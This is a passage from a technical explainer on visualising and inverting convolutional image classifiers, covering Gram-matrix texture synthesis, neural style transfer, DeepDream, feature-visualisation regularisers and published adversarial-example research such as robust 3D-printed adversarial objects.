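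Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn a classifier's activations back into images. Given only the classifier's final output, the predicted class probabilities, the second network could recover the colours and rough outlines of a photograph. However, it had also learned what photographs usually look like, so some of what it recovered may have come from its training rather than from the probabilities.

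The same caution applies to the penalties. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the strength of the total variation penalty separately for early, middle and late layers, partly by looking at the results. At the last layer, their setting gave an average error of 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs. A setting one hundred times weaker matched the activations better, with an error of 5.3%, but they found that images made with much weaker penalties barely resembled anything natural. Much of the natural look of a deep reconstruction therefore comes from the penalty rather than from the activations.

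Without the penalties and the scaling, the objective becomes the content loss of style transfer:

L_content = ½ Σ (F_ij − P_ij)²

Here F_ij is the activation of channel i at position j for the new image, and P_ij is the same activation for the photograph. In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) credit this loss to Mahendran and Vedaldi. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the later and fuller account of their method, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) describe style transfer as a combination of their own texture model and Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion.

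### Texture and the Gram matrix

A texture, such as gravel or tree bark, looks much the same throughout. Texture synthesis aims to make a new image that a person cannot tell from another sample of the same material. Portilla and Simoncelli did this in 2000 by measuring a carefully chosen set of statistics over a whole sample and altering random noise until its statistics matched. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same method but took the statistics from a frozen image classifier.

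Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling layer after each block. The blocks have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. The name conv4_2 refers to the second convolutional layer of the fourth block. They left out the fully connected layers at the end, so the input could be any size.

They also made two small changes to VGG-19. The network normally keeps the largest of every four neighbouring activations, and they replaced this with the average, which gave slightly cleaner images. Averaging sends the gradient back through all four activations instead of only the largest. The second change rescaled the weights so that every filter had a mean activation of one, which does not affect the network's output because each layer can undo the scaling of the one before.

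The statistic itself is the Gram matrix. For channels i and j, it multiplies their activations at each position k and adds up the products:

G_ij = Σ F_ik F_jk, summed over k

Take two channels with activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) over three positions. The first channel with itself gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, the second with itself gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the two together give 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The Gram matrix is therefore

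[[5, 2], [2, 2]]

Moving the third position to the front changes the channels to (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The Gram matrix sums the same products in a different order, so it is still [[5, 2], [2, 2]]. The content loss between the two arrangements is 4, because it compares them position by position. If only the first channel is rearranged, the channels are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix falls from 2 to 1. The matrix depends on which channels are active in the same places, but not on where those places are.

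The style loss for one layer compares the Gram matrix G of the new image with the Gram matrix A of the sample:

E = 1/(4N²M²) × Σ (G_ij − A_ij)²

N is the number of channels and M the number of positions. The matrix has N² entries, and each is a sum of M products, so the division stops large layers from dominating. In the example, N = 2 and M = 3, so the divisor is 144. Rearranging only the first channel changes two entries by 1 each and gives a loss of 2/144, or about 0.014.

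To lower this loss, the optimiser needs its gradient with respect to each activation, which is

∂E/∂F_ik = 1/(N²M²) × Σ (G_ij − A_ij) F_jk, summed over j

If channels i and j are active together less often than in the sample, G_ij is below A_ij. Descent then tends to raise channel i at the positions where channel j is already active. Backpropagation carries these changes down to the pixels.

Matching only the first layer's Gram matrix produced images with little structure, similar to filtered noise. Matching the Gram matrices of layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. This required matching about 852,000 numbers, but using one layer at each scale, about 177,000 numbers, worked nearly as well. Even matching only the 1,024 average activations of those layers produced interesting textures. The network had to be trained, since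 the same architecture with random weights failed. A close relative of AlexNet produced poorer textures with a visible grid.

Gatys and colleagues also tested how well objects can be identified from the Gram matrices. They trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer, and its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet class 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. VGG-19 therefore seems to need little information about an image's overall layout to recognise objects. Arrangement on a smaller scale may still matter, because each activation in that layer depends on a large part of the image.

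The Gram matrix also retains some information about position. One source image had a yellow box in its bottom left corner, and the textures synthesised from it had one in the same corner. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that respond strongly only along the edges of the image, possibly because VGG-19 pads its feature maps with zeros.

### Style transfer step by step

Style transfer takes the Gram matrices from a painting and the content activations from a photograph. The 2016 procedure is as follows:

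1. Resize the painting to match the photograph, run it through VGG-19, and store its Gram matrices at conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1.
2. Run the photograph through the network and store its activations at conv4_2.
3. Run an image of white noise through the network and compute αL_content + βL_style, where L_style is the average of E over the five style layers.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the pixels, and update the image with L-BFGS.
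5. Repeat the last two steps with the updated image until the loss stops falling appreciably.

The painting has to be resized because each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over positions, which grows with the size of the image. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) instead divides each matrix by the number of positions, so that images of different sizes can be compared.

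Usually no image matches both the content and style targets exactly, so the weights α and β control the balance between the photograph and the painting. For their main examples, Gatys and colleagues set α/β between 0.0005 and 0.005. The two losses are on different scales, so these small ratios don't mean that content hardly counts. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, conv4_2 has 512 channels of 64 by 64 positions, and the content loss sums about 2.1 million squared differences without averaging them. At a ratio of 0.0001, hardly anything of the photograph was left, while at 0.1 the photograph was clear but had little of the painting's style.

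The choice of content layer also affects the result. When Gatys and colleagues matched the photograph at conv2_2, its fine detail survived and the paint texture seemed merely to lie on top. When they matched it at conv4_2, the edges and colours could change to suit the painting while the objects stayed recognisable. This is expected from feature inversion, where deeper layers leave more of the image undetermined.

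Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise shifted the result slightly towards the layout of the starting image but otherwise had no strong effect. Noise has the advantage that every new sample gives a different picture.

This version of style transfer has no counterpart to the total variation penalty. Gatys and colleagues suggested that the style loss at the lower layers may have a similar effect, since it pulls the small-scale structure of the image towards that of a real painting. Some noise remained, and it was more noticeable when both inputs were photographs, as when they gave a daytime view of London the look of New York at night.

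### Why matching these statistics changes the style

Gatys and colleagues called a result successful if it looked like the painting but showed the objects of the photograph. They acknowledged that this criterion was neither precise nor universally accepted, and did not explain why matching Gram matrices in particular should produce images that meet it.

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave a partial answer. It treated the activations at each position as one sample, so the image in the example above provides three samples, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), in no particular order. It showed that the style loss is proportional to the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples that compares averages of chosen functions of the samples. For the Gram matrix, those functions are the products of pairs of channels. On this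 reading, style transfer moves the distribution of the image's local features towards that of the painting.

If this is right, other ways of matching distributions should also transfer style. Li and colleagues tried several, including matching only the mean activation of each channel and matching both the mean and the standard deviation. All gave reasonable pictures. Matching only the means looked about as good as matching Gram matrices, although the strokes were thicker, so style transfer does not require products between different channels.

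Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, found that Gram matrices generally gave better textures than means did. The two findings are compatible because the content loss provides much of the structure in style transfer, whereas texture synthesis relies on the statistics alone. Both comparisons rely on judging example pictures by eye.

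### Where the statistics fall short

Equal Gram matrices do not guarantee equal distributions. For a single channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Gram matrix divided by the number of positions is

μ² + σ²

Risser and colleagues gave the example of a uniform grey image with brightness 0.707. Its squared mean is 0.5 and its variance is zero, so the two add up to 0.5. An image that is half black and half white has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its squared mean and variance also add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If these brightness values were the activations, the style loss between the two images would be zero.

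More channels add constraints, but also more ways to satisfy them. Risser and colleagues generated random means, variances and correlations for up to 64 channels, and in every case they found another distribution with the same Gram matrix and different variances. The calculation assumes that some image can produce any given set of activations, which real networks do not guarantee, especially when several layers must match at once. But they did see the predicted problem in practice, with brightness and contrast drifting across large synthesised textures. They also reported ghostly overlapping patterns and a need to tune the weights for each image. To fix these problems, they matched the whole histogram of each channel's activations as well as the Gram matrix.

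The method also struggles with regular patterns over long distances, and Gatys and colleagues noted failures on brick walls. Each activation covers a limited area of the image, and the Gram matrix discards the relative positions of these areas, so nothing keeps distant rows of bricks in line. Risser and colleagues report that Berger and Memisevic (2016) addressed this by also matching the products between feature maps and shifted copies of them. In the small example, multiplying each value of the first channel by its right-hand neighbour and adding the results gives 0 for (1, 0, 2) and 2 for (2, 1, 0), so this statistic detects the rearrangement. *Conditional Generative ConvNets for Exemplar-based Texture Synthesis* (2019) mentions another extension, which constrains the image's spectrum, meaning the strength of the waves that make it up.

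The same limitation applies to paintings. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that the original method works well for repetitive styles but otherwise often falls short of people's expectations. A person might count the choice of subject or the composition as part of a painter's style, and averages over positions can hardly capture either. The method can also transfer things that a person might call content. Gatys and colleagues pointed out that an image cannot take on the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* without acquiring shapes that resemble its stars.

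The method also depended heavily on the VGG architecture and gave poor results with ResNets.

### DeepDream

In June 2015, shortly before the first style transfer paper, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, described the technique that became known as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph, but has no second image to match and no chosen class. The user picks a layer, and the program changes the photograph to strengthen whatever is already active there. A usual objective is

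maximise ½ Σ F_ij²

over all channels i and positions j of the layer. The gradient of this sum with respect to each activation is the activation itself, so strong activations get a stronger push than weak ones.

In the two-pixel network from the beginning, the starting image determines which feature grows most. The image (0.5, 0.2) has h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.7, and the gradient of ½(h1² + h2²) with respect to the pixels is 0.8 × (2, −1) + 0.7 × (1, 1) = (2.3, −0.1). A step of 0.1 gives (0.73, 0.19), with h1 = 1.27 and h2 = 0.92. Starting from (0.2, 0.5), where h1 = −0.1 and h2 = 0.7, the same step gives h1 = −0.08 and h2 = 0.83.

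In a large network, this produces a feedback loop. If part of a cloud slightly activates bird-related channels, the first step makes it more bird-like, which activates those channels more strongly, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Low layers mostly add strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers add complex shapes or whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves turned into birds and insects. The network behind many of the pictures had been trained mostly on images of animals, so it often produced animals, including mixtures labelled "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish" in the post.

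Common implementations of DeepDream shift the image by a small random amount (jitter) before each step, so that a pattern cannot depend on exact pixel positions. They also start with a small version of the photograph and enlarge it in stages, processing it at each scale so that both large and small patterns can develop. Mordvintsev and colleagues fed the output back in and zoomed in slightly each time, producing an endless sequence of scenes. Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, made animations this way with the code that Google released in July 2015, switching between layers during the zoom.

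The blog post also covered ordinary feature visualisation. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and optimised the image for the class "dumbbell", the results included muscular arms. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. This explanation is plausible, and visualisations like these could help to find faulty training data. But the images alone do not show how much the classifier relies on arms, and the post describes no test on photographs of dumbbells without them.

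The tools for art and for analysis remained closely linked. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the visualisation library Lucid, describing it as based on the DeepDream work and able to produce images for both purposes.

### DeepDream and an attack on the same photograph

An adversarial attack usually pushes an image away from the class the network favours, while DeepDream amplifies whatever is already active in an inner layer. In the two-pixel network, the attack on (0.5, 0.2) changed h1's lead of 0.1 to a deficit of 0.05. One DeepDream step from the same image increased the lead to 0.35.

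Unlike an attacker, a DeepDream user sets no tight limit on the change to the image and continues until the new shapes are obvious, since they are the purpose. The classifier may well label the result differently, but that would not make it an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person can also see what was added, such as a detailed bird in the sky.

DeepDream shows that following a network's gradient from a photograph does not always produce meaningless noise. The choice of layer, the procedures that favour larger patterns, and the freedom to make large changes can all affect whether a person recognises the result. A typical adversarial attack differs from DeepDream in all three respects, so comparing the two cannot separate their effects.

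### Replacing the optimisation with a second network

Style transfer by optimisation was slow. Gatys and colleagues needed up to an hour to produce an image of about 512 by 512 pixels on a graphics processor of the time. In March 2016, two groups proposed training a network to do style transfer in one pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained a network to do feature inversion in one pass, using a loss that compared pixels. The two groups instead trained their networks with the content and style losses.

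Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained a transformation network T, with weights W, to turn any photograph x into a stylised image. The objective is

minimise the average of L(T(x)) over W

where the average runs over many photographs and L combines the content loss, the style loss and a total variation penalty. A frozen VGG-16 network computes the first two. The gradient still passes back through the frozen network to the pixels of the stylised image, but then continues into T and changes its weights. After training, T produces an image in a single pass, and the frozen network is no longer necessary.

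Each style needed its own transformation network, which Johnson and colleagues trained on about 80,000 photographs in roughly four hours. The trained network stylised a 256 by 256 pixel image in 0.015 seconds, compared with 15.86 seconds for 500 steps of optimisation. At 512 by 512 pixels, it could process 20 images a second, which is fast enough for video. At these speeds, training a network takes less time overall than optimising each image separately once there are more than about 900 of the smaller images.

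The speed-up of about 1,000 times is relative to a full optimisation, which reaches a lower loss than the network. On 50 photographs in the style of Picasso's *The Muse*, the network reached about the same loss as 50 to 100 steps of optimisation. One hundred steps take about 3.2 seconds, so the network was roughly 100 to 200 times faster for the same loss. Johnson and colleagues judged the network's pictures similar in quality to those made by optimisation.

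They also noticed that people and the faces of animals stayed clear in the stylised images while backgrounds were badly distorted. They suggested that VGG-16 had learned features for people and animals, which appear in its training photographs, and that the transformation network learned to preserve those features. If so, the choice of frozen network affects which parts of a photograph count as content, even though the frozen network is used only during training.

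Ulyanov and colleagues similarly used a frozen network to train a second one, but gave the second network random noise as an additional input so that it could produce varied results. Their texture generator had only about 65,000 weights and produced textures comparable to those from optimisation, hundreds of times faster. For style transfer, they found the results comparable to those from optimisation for some paintings and less impressive for others. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) described the stylised images from both 2016 methods as worse than those from optimisation, and presented changes that made their quality comparable and the generated textures more varied. Researchers soon applied the same idea to attacks, training networks that turn a photograph into an adversarial example in one pass.

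*Scaling Painting Style Transfer* (2022) still optimises each image separately, building on the content and style losses of Gatys and colleagues with VGG-19 and L-BFGS. But for everyday use, people now mostly restyle pictures with general image generators, which can follow a written description or an example image without separate training for each style.

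## Penalties and parameterisations that keep the image recognisable, 2015 to 2018

DeepDream's jitter and staged enlargement were two of many procedures people tried to get clearer pictures out of a classifier. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) brought these procedures together and explained what goes wrong without them. When they optimised an image's pixels to activate a unit and did nothing else, they got noise and fine repeating patterns that activated the unit strongly. Tuning the step size carefully did not help. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects in real photographs tended to appear as well, but the fine patterns still dominated.

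Olah and colleagues described these patterns as closely related to adversarial examples. Their article includes no experiment to test this, but the connection is reasonable because neither procedure favours changes that occur in real photographs.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Olah and colleagues thought that strided convolutions and pooling play an important part in forming the patterns, though they did not claim to understand fully why they form. A strided convolution moves its filters several pixels at a time instead of one, which makes the feature maps smaller than the image.

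Suppose that a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. Every second pixel then lies under two filter positions, and the pixels in between lie under only one. If all the filter's weights are 1 and raising any of its outputs by one raises the objective by one, the gradient along the row is

1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, …

In two dimensions the values are 1, 2 and 4, arranged in a grid. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies under four to nine filter positions. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it passes the gradient only to the largest activation in each group.

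Gradient ascent adds this grid to the image at every step. The calculation is correct, since a pixel under two filter positions affects the output more than its neighbour does. But the grid reflects the spacing of the filters, so it would appear whether the unit detects dogs or cars.

### Penalising fine detail

A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has a high frequency, and a slow change across the image has a low one. The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies, for example with total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for feature inversion. With β = 2, the alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 4, compared with 0.25 for a gradual rise from 0 to 1 over five pixels.

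Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, write such methods as

new x = r(x) + ε × gradient of the activation

where r is any operation that makes the image more regular. It need not have a derivative, so r can be a procedure that nobody could easily write as a penalty. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, combined blurring with a rule that set pixels to zero if they had small values or little effect on the activation.

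Blurring weakens an image's high frequencies more than its low ones. For example, a small blur might replace each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This leaves uniform brightness unchanged. A wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 85% of its height, one that repeats every four pixels keeps half, and a strict alternation disappears. Olah and colleagues point out that repeated blurring is equivalent to penalising the squared size of each wave, weighted by its frequency. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, express the same penalty in terms of pixels, as the squared differences between neighbours, which is total variation with β = 2.

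Some people blurred the gradient instead of the image, which slows the growth of a fine pattern but cannot stop it if the gradient keeps adding to it. Suppose each gradient step would add 1 to the height of the four-pixel wave, and blurring halves the wave. If the program blurs the gradient, the wave gains 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after ten steps. If it blurs the image after each step, it also halves the height built up so far, so the height goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never exceeds 1.

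Baust and colleagues compared blurring the gradient with blurring the image, using VGG-19's "king crab" class. Blurring only the gradient produced fine detail and little else. Blurring the image, either alone or together with the gradient, produced coarse structure as well, and some of these pictures showed people holding the crab, as in the training photographs. The comparison used only a few examples, judged by eye.

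Blurring also softens real edges, as total variation did in feature inversion. A bilateral filter softens them less because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Another remedy is to require that the image still activates the unit after small random changes. The objective becomes

minimise the average of L(f(t(x))) over random transformations t

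together with any penalties. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote jitter in this form, with t as a random shift. The program does not calculate the average. It draws one shift at each step, and the average emerges over many steps.

Jitter averages out the checkerboard. In the row whose gradient was 1, 2, 1, 2, a shift of one pixel swaps the two values, so over many steps every pixel receives 1.5 on average. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly explained that jitter counterbalances the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. They found that it made preferred images crisper and helped larger structures appear.

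It also acts on fine patterns that have nothing to do with strides. Consider a linear unit with four inputs and weights

w = (3, −1, 3, −1)

which is a uniform weight of 1 plus an alternation of plus and minus 2. If no pixel may change by more than 1, the change (1, −1, 1, −1) raises the unit's activation most, by 8. Shift the image by one pixel, with the last pixel moving to the front, and the same change lowers the activation by 8. Over the two positions its average effect is zero. Brightening all four pixels by 1 raises the activation by only 4 but does so in both positions, so this is the change that survives the averaging.

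Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations work well, especially alongside a penalty on high frequencies. For most pictures in their article, they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it up or down by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. They repeated this with new random amounts at each of 2,560 steps.

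Random changes can also show which parts of an image matter. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes images in which every pixel has an opacity as well as a colour. At each step, the program lays the image over a new random background and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Making an area opaque lowers this multiplier, so areas that hardly affect the unit should stay transparent.

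### A generator network as a learned prior

Pixel penalties and small rotations contain very little information about what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced them with a second network that had learned this from data. Their generator G takes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. It was trained to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The training loss favoured images that matched the original's pixels and activations and that a third network could not distinguish from real photographs.

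To visualise a unit h, they froze the generator and the classifier and optimised only the code y:

maximise h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ over y

They used λ = 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce. A generator that worked from an early convolutional layer produced images full of repeated fragments, while one that worked from a fully connected layer produced whole objects, perhaps because each number in its code can affect the entire picture.

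The results looked far more like photographs than earlier preferred images did. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had inferred from fooling images that classifiers learn local features more than overall structure. They changed their minds after the 2016 pictures showed single, well-formed lamps and birds, which suggested that the output units do contain information about structure.

The structure in these pictures could have come from the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. For one network they cut each altered photograph into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. With the generator unchanged, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects,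 false colours and washed-out detail. The generator can therefore produce images unlike the ones it learned from when optimising for the classifier's output requires them.

This is good evidence that the generator does not determine the result, but it does not settle the question for ordinary classifiers. Training a network to tell a whole bird from the same bird in shuffled quarters encourages it to learn how the parts fit together, whereas training it only on whole birds may not. The alterations were also large, and a test of this kind cannot show whether a smaller detail in a picture came from the unit or from the generator.

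Nguyen and colleagues got worse pictures when they used the generator with GoogLeNet, and worse still with a ResNet, both of which are less like CaffeNet in design. They had chosen their settings by looking for the best pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so choosing the most recognisable picture is not a way to find the one that activates the unit most.

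Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, nobody can tell whether the grass contributed, whereas grass in an optimised image suggests that it did. This inference is fair when the penalty is weak, but a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers on lawns may add grass because the two usually occur together.

It is safer to treat such a picture as a hypothesis and test it on photographs. In an example reported in their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues optimised images until a captioning network produced the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed branches without birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and removed the bird with editing software. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that it could do so when the image contained none.

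### From no penalty to real photographs

Olah and colleagues arranged all these methods on a spectrum, from optimisation with no restrictions to a search through real photographs.

| Method | What restricts the image | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Nothing, or only the range of pixel values | Fine patterns that do not occur in photographs |
| Frequency penalty | Total variation or blurring | Real edges suffer too |
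| Random transformations | The image must work after shifts, rotations and scaling | Works best with another regulariser |
| Learned prior | A model trained on photographs | Unclear what came from the network and what from the prior |
| Dataset examples | Only existing photographs | Unclear which part of a photograph activated the unit |

The last two drawbacks are closely related. Many things occur together in real photographs, and a strong prior reproduces those combinations in the optimised image. Weak regularisation avoids these misleading correlations, but the resulting images are less informative about how the network behaves on the images it will actually receive.

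In the survey's probabilistic account, each step moves the image partly towards a higher probability of the chosen class and partly towards a higher probability of being a natural image, p(x). With no regulariser, p(x) is the same for every image, so static is as acceptable as a photograph. A penalty on squared pixel values corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution around the average image, and a generator corresponds to a much more detailed p(x). On this reading, the finished image always depends on both the network and the chosen p(x).

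Recognisable pictures can mislead even without a strong prior, because optimisation usually produces one extreme example of what activates a unit. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures appeared to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between the images' Gram matrices, a statistic borrowed from style transfer. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, the added term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

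### Changing the variables instead of the objective

Blurring the gradient does not fit comfortably on the spectrum, because it slows fine patterns without forbidding them. Olah and colleagues classed it as preconditioning, which means changing the direction and speed of descent while leaving the objective as it is. Preconditioning is equivalent to optimising a different set of variables. If the image is x = Mz for some matrix M, and g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, then a gradient step on z changes the image by

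ε M Mᵀ g

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Blurring the gradient amounts to choosing an M for which M Mᵀ is the blur.

The two-pixel image is enough to show the effect. Describe it by its mean brightness u and the difference v between its pixels, so that

a = u + v/2 and b = u − v/2

One unit of u changes both pixels by 1, while one unit of v changes each by a half. The gradient of h1 = 2a − b with respect to (u, v) is (1, 1.5). From pixel values (0.5, 0.2), a step of 0.1 in the new variables leads to (0.675, 0.225), so both pixels brighten and the difference between them grows from 0.3 to 0.45. The ordinary pixel step led to (0.7, 0.1), which darkened the second pixel and increased the difference to 0.6.

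For full-sized images, Olah and colleagues optimised Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make up an image, instead of pixel values. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so pixels are strongly correlated. Fourier coefficients are not correlated in this way if the relation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. Low frequencies are much stronger in photographs than high ones, so the researchers scaled the variables to give all frequencies equal energy. An equal step in every scaled variable then changes the broad shapes a lot and the fine detail very little. The researchers also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs and chose colour variables that vary separately.

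The images improved considerably and formed in fewer steps, although Olah and colleagues warned that different settings make a fair comparison hard. The same change of variables later gave an appealing result in style transfer with a network other than VGG.

Attackers usually use the fast gradient sign method, which takes the steepest step when L∞ distance measures the size of a change. Olah and colleagues observed that this direction increases high frequencies, while the decorrelated one reduces them. For h1, a sign step of 0.1 moves the image from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.1), which changes only the difference between the pixels and leaves their mean brightness the same.

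### How new variables lead to a different minimum

If M is invertible, the new step is zero only where the old one was, so the minima stay where they were. But the set of starting points that lead to each minimum, called its basin of attraction, can change.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this by minimising (z² − 1)² separately for two variables, x and y. The four solutions are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). From random starting points, x and y are as likely to end with opposite signs as with the same sign.

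Now write x = p + s and y = q + s, where p and q are separate variables and s is shared. The slope of the function is 4z(z² − 1). If x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, the slopes are −1.5 and about 0.4. With separate variables and a step size of 0.1, x moves up to 0.65 and y moves down to −0.14, and they end at (1, −1). With the shared variable, x also moves with y's slope and y with x's:

change in x = −0.1 × (2 × −1.5 + 0.4) = 0.26

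change in y = −0.1 × (−1.5 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.07

This gives x = 0.76 and y = −0.03. The next step takes y above zero, and the pair ends at (1, 1). A start at (0.5, −0.5) still leads to the solution (1, −1), but that solution's basin is now smaller.

The article compares a series of images made for objectives that change gradually, such as from one unit to another. When the images are optimised separately, eyes and other landmarks appear in different places, which hides the smaller differences that matter. The article therefore gives the images a shared, usually coarser, set of variables, which makes the landmarks more likely to line up.

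Whether the Fourier variables help in the same way is uncertain. They might lead to different minima, or only speed up progress towards an image that ordinary descent would reach eventually. Olah and colleagues found some evidence for each view. Ordinary descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged. But with every other regulariser switched off, the Fourier variables still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. If neither method has reached a minimum when it stops, the image depends on the optimisation path as well as the objective.

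### The same averaging in an attack

Early adversarial examples were fragile, much like the fine patterns in visualisations. Printed ones could still fool a classifier when photographed from almost straight ahead, but changing the angle or distance often restored the correct label. Some researchers concluded that physical systems might not be at risk in practice.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed the weakness by optimising over the changes in advance. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

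maximise the average of [log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))] over random t

Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and d measures how different the two look after the same transformation. The method measures d in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. Like jitter, it samples new transformations at each step and backpropagates through them. Its main addition to jitter is the penalty that keeps x′ close to x.

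They first attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and brightness changes. Over 1,000 new random transformations per image, the classifier InceptionV3 assigned the adversarial versions to the target class 96.4% of the time on average. Under the same transformations, it classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time and the adversarial versions 0.9% of the time.

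For solid objects, the variables were the colours of the object's surface, and t produced a picture of the object from a random angle. For a fixed pose and lighting, every pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. A standard graphics program supplied the weights for each new pose. Across ten objects with 20 target classes each, the success rate averaged 83.4%, though it was much lower for a minority of the 200 combinations.

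Athalye and colleagues then added camera noise and printing errors to the transformations and had two of the objects 3D-printed in colour. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Printed object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are a small sample, and the photographs were not a random selection of views, but the result shows that such objects can exist. It also undermines defences that randomly transform an image before classifying it, because an attacker can include those transformations in the average.

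Athalye and colleagues generally needed larger perturbations to make adversarial examples robust to a wider range of transformations. With the four-input unit, for example, an attacker who knows the image's exact position can raise the activation by 8 while changing each pixel by 1, but one who must allow for a shift has to brighten every pixel by 2 to get the same increase. Some of the altered images were visibly different from the originals, though people could still identify the object. The method doesn't guarantee robustness to transformations outside the chosen range, and no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

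### Does surviving a transformation make an image meaningful?

Random transformations made visualisations clearer, but a pattern that survives them is not necessarily one that a person would recognise. The pattern on the adversarial turtle still fools the classifier when the angle, distance and lighting change, yet a person looking at it sees a turtle.

The pattern could contain some features of a rifle that are too faint or too scattered for people to notice. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, its most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The perturbation therefore seems to push the network towards a group of related classes and not just over one boundary. But these labels do not establish that the pattern looks like a rifle. A network could place revolvers near rifles for reasons unrelated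 to visible shape, and Athalye and colleagues did not ask people what the altered surfaces looked like.

The ranges of transformation also count against the idea that surviving transformations is what makes an image meaningful. Olah and colleagues rotated their images by at most 5 degrees and scaled them by at most 5%, and got recognisable pictures. Athalye and colleagues used much wider ranges, including rotation to any angle for the solid objects, but got patterns that do not look like the target.

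The two experiments differ in other ways that probably matter more. The attack penalises visible change, so a clear picture of a rifle on the turtle's shell would incur too large a penalty. A visualisation has no original to stay close to, and Olah and colleagues' variables favoured broad shapes over fine detail. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* comes close to separating these factors, though it was not designed as a test. It optimises the surface of a model rabbit across random views, much as Athalye and colleagues did, but it maximises a feature's activation, uses Fourier variables and does not penalise departures from an original surface. The resulting rabbit is covered in plainly visible patterns.

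## Robust and non-robust features, from 2017

Blurring, jitter and generator networks make optimised images more recognisable without changing the classifier. Training the classifier differently can also make its gradients lead to recognisable images without these techniques. Researchers discovered this while trying to defend networks against adversarial examples.

### An attack with many small steps

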